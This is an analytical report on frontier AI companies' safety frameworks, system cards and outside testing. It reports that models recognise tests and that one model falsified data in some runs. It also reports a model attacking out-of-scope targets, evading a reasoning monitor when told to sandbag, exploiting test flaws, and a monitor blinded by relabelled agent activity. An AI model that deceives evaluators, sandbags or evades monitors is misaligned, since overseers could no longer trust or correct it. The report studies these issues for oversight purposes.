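OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It kept the duties attached to the "High" and "Critical" levels, including one to halt development at "Critical" if OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards. An earlier version had also set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, because the existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but the 2025 version has no such commitment.

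Meta's first framework promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Two conditions limited its commitments from the start. A model reached the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model might not qualify if a rival's was equally dangerous. And Meta promised security only as far as was "commercially practicable". Meta has since retreated further, according to the outside experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause near danger thresholds, which the experts called "moving the goalposts". For Meta, this finding is weaker evidence than a comparison of its earlier and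 later frameworks would be, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. The texts of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks support the finding for those two companies.

### The case for revising the promises

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what already exists. Suppose rivals' models give an attacker a 10% chance of success, and a new model would raise it to 11%. The absolute risk would be 11%, but the marginal risk would be one percentage point.

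But every company can make this argument at the same time. Five developers could each add one point of risk and truthfully describe their own share as small, while together they add five. Chemical companies faced a similar free-riding problem under Responsible Care. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem and concludes that outside bodies should govern all frontier developers. Williams and Freund reply that this reasoning should lead the company to push harder for regulation than it does. They add that an actual pause might have helped solve the problem, because a warning that costly would have been credible. Reporting high risk while continuing to sell the product won't have the same effect.

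The second argument is that the early thresholds were badly specified. Anthropic (2026) writes that models approached its thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later levels may also be impossible for a company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged that the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

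A company that learns its threshold is ambiguous has good reason to rewrite it, and the new version should be clearer. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that its threshold for AI research meant a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling in researchers' productivity. Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its threshold less specific by removing the figure "twice as fast".

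Supporters of the rewrite also argue that it lets Anthropic be more candid. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to support it, largely because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that the new reports depend on Anthropic's own account of itself, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added disclosure.

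Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objects that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment. Their complaint has some merit even if the footnote allowed the change. Anthropic received credit for the 2023 policy as the first public commitment of its kind, and kept that credit for more than two years before withdrawing the hardest part. The American companies that announced share buybacks and did not complete them benefited in a similar way.

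### Learning, decoupling or avoiding a breach

When a company rewrites its policy, it lowers its promise to fit what it is willing to do, which is not decoupling in the classic sense. The rewrite is some evidence that the promise had force, because a company that felt free to ignore its framework would not have needed to amend it. Anthropic also says its framework led it to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it put in place in May 2025. But if a company loosens a rule whenever the rule is about to apply, the rule never affects the decisions it was written for. The timing and cause of a change are therefore better evidence of whether a framework constrains a company than the change itself.

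Anthropic's October 2024 revision looks mostly like learning from experience. The company had reviewed its first year and voluntarily published a list of shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The new rule was easier to meet, but it responded to a specific finding.

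Anthropic's change of May 2025 is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. It called the revision minor and put the standard into effect for the first time that month. As far as the company's published history shows, no test result prompted the change. A wish to avoid openly breaking its own commitment explains the revision at least as well as learning does.

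Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 has elements of both. On 10 February, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only the higher one. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, although the old policy did not yet require one. It also explained the rewrite at length and took on new reporting duties.

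Since then, Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently in July 2026. This resembles the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell predict, but the revisions have not all gone in one direction. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The company has also met some of its Roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October Anthropic completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, after comparing the system's results with those of outsiders paid to find flaws. Anthropic set this goal itself and was also the one to judge that it had been met.

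A simpler test of all these revisions under the Seoul commitments is whether the company published the changes and its reasons for them. Anthropic did so in 2026. xAI and Google DeepMind apparently did not, since Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the passages the two companies weakened. Any company could have met this duty with a page of explanation, and failing to do so is closer to a breach than most of the changes themselves.

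The clauses about rivals conflict more seriously with the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stop if no safeguard suffices, with no exception for what competitors do. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may define them by marginal risk. The wording allows this, but the company would then be promising only to be no worse than its competitors.

Anthropic soon reached the higher threshold it had kept. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share-offering document of 10 November 2026 in which the company stated that it had met the threshold for AI research, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Twenty days later, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since April, its policy had explicitly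 left it free to pause even when the policy did not require it. An optional pause may protect people as well as a promised one would, but outsiders cannot predict it from the framework, and they have no written commitment to cite if the company ends it early.

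## What companies report about their own tests

Outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's system cards to find out what it tested. A card is better evidence of practice than a framework because it contains specific claims about a specific model, and anyone who later tests that model may contradict them. But the company still chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides which results to publish.

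### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The broadest comparison of these accounts is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. It drew on system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

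Risk assessment is the area closest to the testing promises, and it has six indicators. Three cover the company's own work: which dangers it tested for, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether it ran trials with people. The other three cover the role of outsiders: independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

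| Company | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

(The index's text gives OpenAI an overall C+, but its score is just under the 2.3 that a C+ represents.)

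No company scored above C+ on risk assessment. On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments of uneven quality with little outside input. Judging by the reviewers' evidence sheets, missing information may be one reason for the low grades. The institute found no company that had described a trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, or an independent review of that model's safety evaluations, which are two of the six indicators.

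The grades are rough. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are truthful. An F may mean that a company ran no tests or that it published none. The panel also includes campaigners for AI regulation, such as Sneha Revanur, who heads the advocacy group Encode.

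These problems matter most for close calls, such as the institute's judgment that OpenAI leads on risk assessment when three companies have the same letter grade. They matter less for the gap between those three and the other companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the previous edition found the same gap.

### One danger across six models

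The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets are more useful than the grades because they list what each company reported testing. The table uses this evidence to compare six of the nine flagship models on biological and chemical weapons.

| Model | What the company reported testing | Comparison with people | Declared risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Red-teaming by eleven experts; long virology tasks; virology questions with images; evading the screening of DNA orders; predicting what biological sequences do | Experts' scores | Below the threshold for new weapons; unsure about known ones, so strict safeguards apply |
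| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Virology and laboratory troubleshooting; unwritten laboratory know-how; protein and DNA design | Scientists with PhDs | High, below Critical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Multiple-choice and open questions; attack scenarios written by experts; early results from a laboratory trial | What people could do with the web alone | Below the first threshold and the alert level that precedes it |
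| Muse Spark (Meta) | Scientific knowledge; laboratory debugging; multi-step scientific tasks | None listed; compared with other models | High before safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Biology knowledge; laboratory troubleshooting; reading papers; genetic cloning; chemistry with harmful uses | Human baselines | None |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Nothing | None | None |

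Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio, but they judge the results against different thresholds, so the declared levels don't rank the models by danger. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High partly because it beat expert baselines on some tests of knowledge. Google DeepMind found that Gemini could give accurate and usable information, but put it below the threshold because its instructions for critical stages were not new, complete or detailed enough. Either model might have received a different label under the other company's rules.

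Some of the findings are more specific than one would expect in a purely ceremonial document. Anthropic's experts found Opus 4.7 good at combining published research but weak at new approaches and overconfident about whether a procedure would work. Meta concluded that Muse Spark was high-risk before safeguards, even though it ran its most sensitive tests without outside tools, which tends to understate what a model can do.

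xAI reported tests and human baselines but never stated what the results meant for the release. This is consistent with its framework, which no longer sets capability thresholds. On cyberattacks, xAI reported two benchmarks and noted that Grok 4.1 did about as well as rival models and much worse than human professionals. One of the index's reviewers saw "gaping holes" in its assessment, including a lack of any data on AI research.

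Mistral promised at Seoul to tell the public how it was assessing severe risks. It has not kept that promise, though it may have tested Mistral Large 3 privately. Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, also published no details of dangerous-capability evaluations for its flagship model. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, published none either. Outside the leading group, then, a company's signature is a poor guide to whether it will report any tests.

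It also matters whether a company tested the version it released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did, according to the evidence sheets. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests but described the changes. The model's card also refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details, so it is harder to tell which tests the company repeated on the new model.

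Even the leading companies differ in how much they publish. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "a light read" and noted that Anthropic's cards contain much that OpenAI's leave out.

### Cards that came late or not at all

In 2025, three leading companies released important models without a card at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate card because the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, then said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but xAI had not published the results. It published the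 model's card in late August.

OpenAI's explanation has some support in the White House commitments of July 2023, which cover only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Google's explanation is weaker because the reporting promise applies to significant public releases, with no exception for those a company calls experimental, and the public was already using the model. xAI never signed the White House commitments. At Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments, but it had not agreed to a deadline for reporting on a particular model.

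None of this shows that the companies skipped the tests. But a card published weeks late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in those weeks, and critics lose the chance to object while the release is still getting attention. A company that can publish on time but doesn't is treating the report as less important than the launch.

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, 3 September 2026, and has since corrected it publicly. One correction replaced health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Publishing on time was no longer purely voluntary by then, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model.

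### How scores become a risk level

Astra's card is detailed enough for a reader to trace a biology result from the test to the declared level. The High level concerns help for novices, and OpenAI assumes that novices would struggle most with laboratory work, especially the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. It therefore gave Astra four tests of that knowledge.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
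|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

For three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only one in five experts would beat. For the test of unwritten knowledge, it is the score a person would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

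The last column is needed because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. On the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra scored the equivalent of 38 correct answers out of 60, or 63%, which is below the threshold. It refused the equivalent of another 16. Counting those as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. Leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or about 86%, so Astra is above the threshold either way. A company that wanted a low score could have reported the 63%.

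Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. It added that laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

The evidence that Astra is below Critical is less secure. A model is Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new and built on unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. Astra scored 0.45 at best, against a threshold of 0.75. It also fell short on the other three, but OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and admits they were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

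The new tests replaced two that OpenAI had used to rate GPT-5.5 below Critical. In one, the model had to find which one of five proteins would bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that there was only one right answer because a variable name in the test's software included "single_true". That flaw would have made a model look more capable, so it is unlikely to have hidden a danger. The other test was more misleading because it scored DNA designs against another program's predictions, so a high score might mean only that the model had copied that program's mistakes. OpenAI found and published these faults, which looks more like learning than decoupling, but readers of the earlier card had no way of knowing about them.

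### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Benchmarks have saturated fastest in cybersecurity. Many of the standard tests there are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. With one attempt per challenge, Opus 4.7 solved an average of 96% of one such set, Cybench, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models had saturated nearly all tests of this kind.

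OpenAI retired two of its cyber tests for the same reason, and it may soon have to retire some of the replacements. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. On SRE-Bench, which was new to OpenAI's cards and asks models to take software apart without seeing its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts.

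A model may score highly partly because it remembers published flaws. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test using only flaws published after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

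A saturated test can still serve as a warning, but it can't support a claim that a model is safe. To decide whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI needed to know whether it could break into well-defended systems without help, so its experts had it attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It broke through the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

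OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Sol High for cybersecurity only two months earlier. The laboratory exercise also found more than an outside firm did. Irregular, which tests AI systems for attack skills, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges but never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. A company with only Irregular's results could have defended a High rating. The rating therefore depended on how much time and effort the company was willing to put into looking for the danger.

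### From fixed tests to staff judgment

Saturation has also changed how Anthropic decides whether a model can automate AI research. For Opus 4.7, the company still ran a range of engineering tasks but did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. It relied instead on a measure of how fast its models' general capabilities were improving, which showed no sustained doubling of the pace, and on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. The officer talked to staff, watched how research was going, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones.

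Staff judgment is useful because people who use a model every day see whether it can choose a promising experiment or notice that a result makes no sense, which short tasks rarely measure. But outsiders can't repeat a judgment the way they can repeat a test, and the person making it works for a company that would be worse off if the answer were different. Staff surveys have a similar weakness, because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

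When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it also relied on its overall progress, which is some reassurance that judgment need not be lenient. The declaration would be more convincing if outsiders had been able to check the earlier judgments too.

OpenAI still relies mainly on tests to assess this danger, and the tests also have flaws. For GPT-5.5, one of the four tests consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed OpenAI's own research by at least a day. The company later found that some of them could not be solved under test conditions. Unsolvable problems make a model look less capable than it is, so this test could have contributed to wrongly placing a model below the threshold. OpenAI has since dropped it. On a test that OpenAI kept, Astra fixed the equivalent of 32 out of 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, some of which had taken researchers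 days. That result was still below the level that OpenAI associates with High.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Companies check this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test. In safety tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra mentioned this in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. It did so in 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

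In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the test and Apollo had only a few days to examine the model.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the final step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that at least part of the improvement is real, although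 a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack targets outside its task. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell whether it would have attacked systems it believed to be real.

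For dangerous-capability evaluations, the greater worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. To test whether it would notice, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, whereas the monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. It did not find Astra sandbagging without instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the biology scores are too low, but OpenAI can't rule that out by reading Astra's reasoning.

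No commitment required OpenAI to test whether its own tests could be fooled, but it did so and published the unflattering results. This counts against the view that its card is mainly for show.

### Where testing has become deeper

The best evidence of whether a model helps people cause harm comes from uplift studies, and companies have run several. Anthropic ran a trial of whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for a creative expert biologist. In another trial, it asked scientists with PhDs to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised laboratory trial, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, in which novices worked on tasks from a biological threat scenario. Some had AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet.

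These trials measure the danger much more directly than a quiz does, but they are slow. All of them used older models than the flagships in the July index. As of June, OpenAI had not mentioned a new randomised trial since it released GPT-5. A trial on a recent predecessor is still informative, since a new model is unlikely to be much less helpful. But if the trial finds little danger, that result may not hold for the model people are using.

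Some companies that had done little now also report more thoroughly. Meta did not specifically test for self-replication in 2024, but it later reported testing whether Muse Spark would try to copy itself out of the company's control or sabotage AI research. Google used to describe its adversarial testing without giving results, but it now publishes separate reports on severe risks for some of its models.

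Reporting on bias and environmental costs, by contrast, has declined over time, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025), which examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. The paper found that reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures tend to be a low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Many developers in the sample signed no commitments, so the findings can't show that any one signatory broke its word. But the White House commitments listed bias and discrimination as subjects for testing, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and companies seem to have put most of their effort into the last two.

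## How independent the outside testing is

A company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result. The White House and Seoul commitments both mention outside testers, but neither specifies what those testers should receive. Each company decides this for each of its models, and its choices largely determine whether an outside test could find a danger.

### What the company decides before an outside test

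Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that outsiders do for leading AI developers. They may check the company's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests, examine the model with their own methods, or lend expertise, for instance by designing virology tests for the company's staff to use. Lending expertise can improve a test a great deal, but it doesn't check anybody's conclusions. If a company used outside biologists only in this way when testing whether its model would help someone make a pathogen, it could truthfully report outside involvement without having had an outside test.

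Companies often give the biologists a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, because the final version does not exist yet. If training continues, the released model may be able to do more than the one they examined. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outsiders both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for release, which largely avoids the problem.

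Deciding whether to test with safeguards on is harder, because a refusal can look like ignorance, as in Astra's biology tests. To measure what the model knows, the biologists need the company to switch off the filters or provide a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. A company could supply only the public version and present a report full of refusals as evidence that the model knows little about pathogens.

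The time testers have limits what they can find. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests that include some expert red-teaming and techniques devised for the particular model take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which can include uplift studies with human participants, may take several weeks, so a firm with five days can run automated tests but not an uplift study.

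Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack exercise in which the UK institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. A tester limited to the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger even if it ran the test correctly.

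Some findings also depend on information that customers never see. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it knew that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, so the answers alone gave Apollo no reason to doubt the result. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found no such signs in the comparison samples.

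Finally, the company and the testers agree on who may publish the findings. A tester who is not allowed to publish anything can still warn the company, but the public must then rely on the company's account of what the tester found.

### How access has changed since 2024

In 2024, critics complained that AI companies barely used outside evaluators. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o that May partly supports the complaint. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo assessed the model only after OpenAI had released its text version, so their work came too late to influence the first release. However, OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of unreleased checkpoints since GPT-4.

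Government institutes then became regular testers. Britain's began building its team in November 2023 and tested several models before release in its first year. In August 2024, its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Government testers don't need a company's money, and they can use secret intelligence about weapons and attackers. But the agreements are voluntary, so an institute can ask for more time but can't insist on it.

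Test periods then reportedly got shorter. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut its time for safety testing. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, and that METR expected more effort would have drawn higher scores from the models. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR's account means that its scores were probably too low, but it doesn't show that the models were dangerous.

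Outside testers had much deeper access to GPT-5.5 in 2026. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that both government institutes had tested early versions, and that Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan and FAR.AI had each tested for specific dangers. The UK institute also received prototypes of the safeguards, the design of the monitoring system and the monitoring models' reasoning. It then found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI probably would not have shared the design of its defences if it had wanted only symbolic testing.

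More access has not always come with more time. Apollo, for example, had only a few days with GPT-6 Astra. But some outside work no longer depends on a release date. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could therefore study models that customers might never use, but it could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

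### Who runs the tests and who pays

Companies still run most of the tests they report. The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Companies ran 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

The study also found that the same few evaluators test different developers' models, and that some receive money from companies whose models they help evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. This makes outside testing fragile, because a few funders could withdraw much of its support. It doesn't prove bias, since a young field with few qualified testers may naturally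 have few funders.

The 68% figure measures how often system cards mention outsiders, not how much the outsiders contribute. A short quiz and a month of red-teaming each count as one evaluation, and tests that no card mentions aren't counted.

A research group can measure AI companies' progress while also working for them. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists OpenAI as a client for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and for a later audit of its data. It also lists Google DeepMind as a client for model evaluations. FrontierMath does not test for dangerous abilities.

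For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether independent organisations had tested their best public model for dangers before release. It defined "independent" as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Five companies returned the survey:

- **OpenAI** listed only METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It described Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio as free of governance ties, but did not include them among the testers without a material commercial dependency. OpenAI also gives testers free use of its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive.
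- **Google DeepMind** named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It pays its testers and said that payment never depends on their conclusions.
- **Meta** named eight organisations, including Apollo, SecureBio and Deloitte. Another was Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49% stake in 2025, so Scale AI clearly did not meet the survey's definition.
- **Anthropic** named the UK institute's cyber tests and otherwise referred to its system cards and website.
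- **Z.ai** had commissioned no outside testing before release.

Payment alone is a poor measure of independence, since testers have to pay their staff. Whether a tester could afford to lose the client matters more, but the survey answers give little information about that.

The answers on access are more encouraging. OpenAI and Meta gave at least one tester a helpful-only or similar version of a model, and Google DeepMind switched off the safeguards relevant to each tester's field. None of the three reported giving testers direct access to a model's weights or internal activity, the deepest level on the survey's list.

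Two companies said that outside testers' longest continuous access before release was "more than two weeks", choosing that option over "more than three weeks". By the UK institute's estimates, that is enough for a standard assessment but short for a trial with human participants. One company said that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff were already using the model widely. Such tests can still protect the public, but they come too late to guard against the model sabotaging the company's systems.

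The companies have different rules for publishing outside test results. OpenAI requires testers to get approval before publishing pre-release results, and it has the final say on what goes into its system cards. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review that may lead to redactions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries and decides what they contain, so a reader of Gemini's card can't tell whether Apollo would have described its findings differently.

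### The companies' case for limiting access

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, recommends giving assessors the minimum information they need. Its main concern is security. Attackers would most like to steal a model without safeguards, so the forum wants testers to prove they can protect one before they get access. It also wants to protect trade secrets such as training data. These concerns are reasonable and likely to grow. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warns that evaluators already struggle to get access and that stricter security will make it harder.

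Expertise is also scarce, since few people know both how to draw out a model's abilities and how a biological or cyber attack works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field of a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working on a longer assessment with OpenAI.

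In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI adds that outside tests can mislead when evaluators set them up badly. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to explain how they checked for such problems. It also asks those measuring capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This gives the company some influence over the method, though testers can still add stronger ones.

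The forum's case is weakest where it makes the amount of outside scrutiny depend on a company's own findings. It suggests that a targeted check may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, and that models near one might also benefit from independent methods. But the company usually relies on its own tests to judge how close a model is. If those tests missed a danger, outsiders would have less opportunity to find it when their scrutiny was most needed.

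### Evaluators inside the companies

Security concerns do not always justify giving evaluators less access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that evaluators should work in a company's offices, with access similar to that of employees. The company can then supervise them and control what they take away, so it can safely show them more than it would send to an outside firm. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

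| Assessment | People and time | What the evaluators examined or will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents | A narrow range of internal activity |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | A small team, six days | How OpenAI's agents came to attack another company's systems | No chance to question the model involved |
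| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models might covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Members of its team, six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Covers only tests run after a model's main training |

In its pilot at Anthropic, METR used such access to find several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting relabeled an AI agent's activity, and the monitoring system then ignored it. METR noted that some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which outside experts don't get by questioning an unreleased model.

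In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that such secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A rule that protects all trade secrets could therefore stop evaluators from publishing the evidence for a worrying conclusion.

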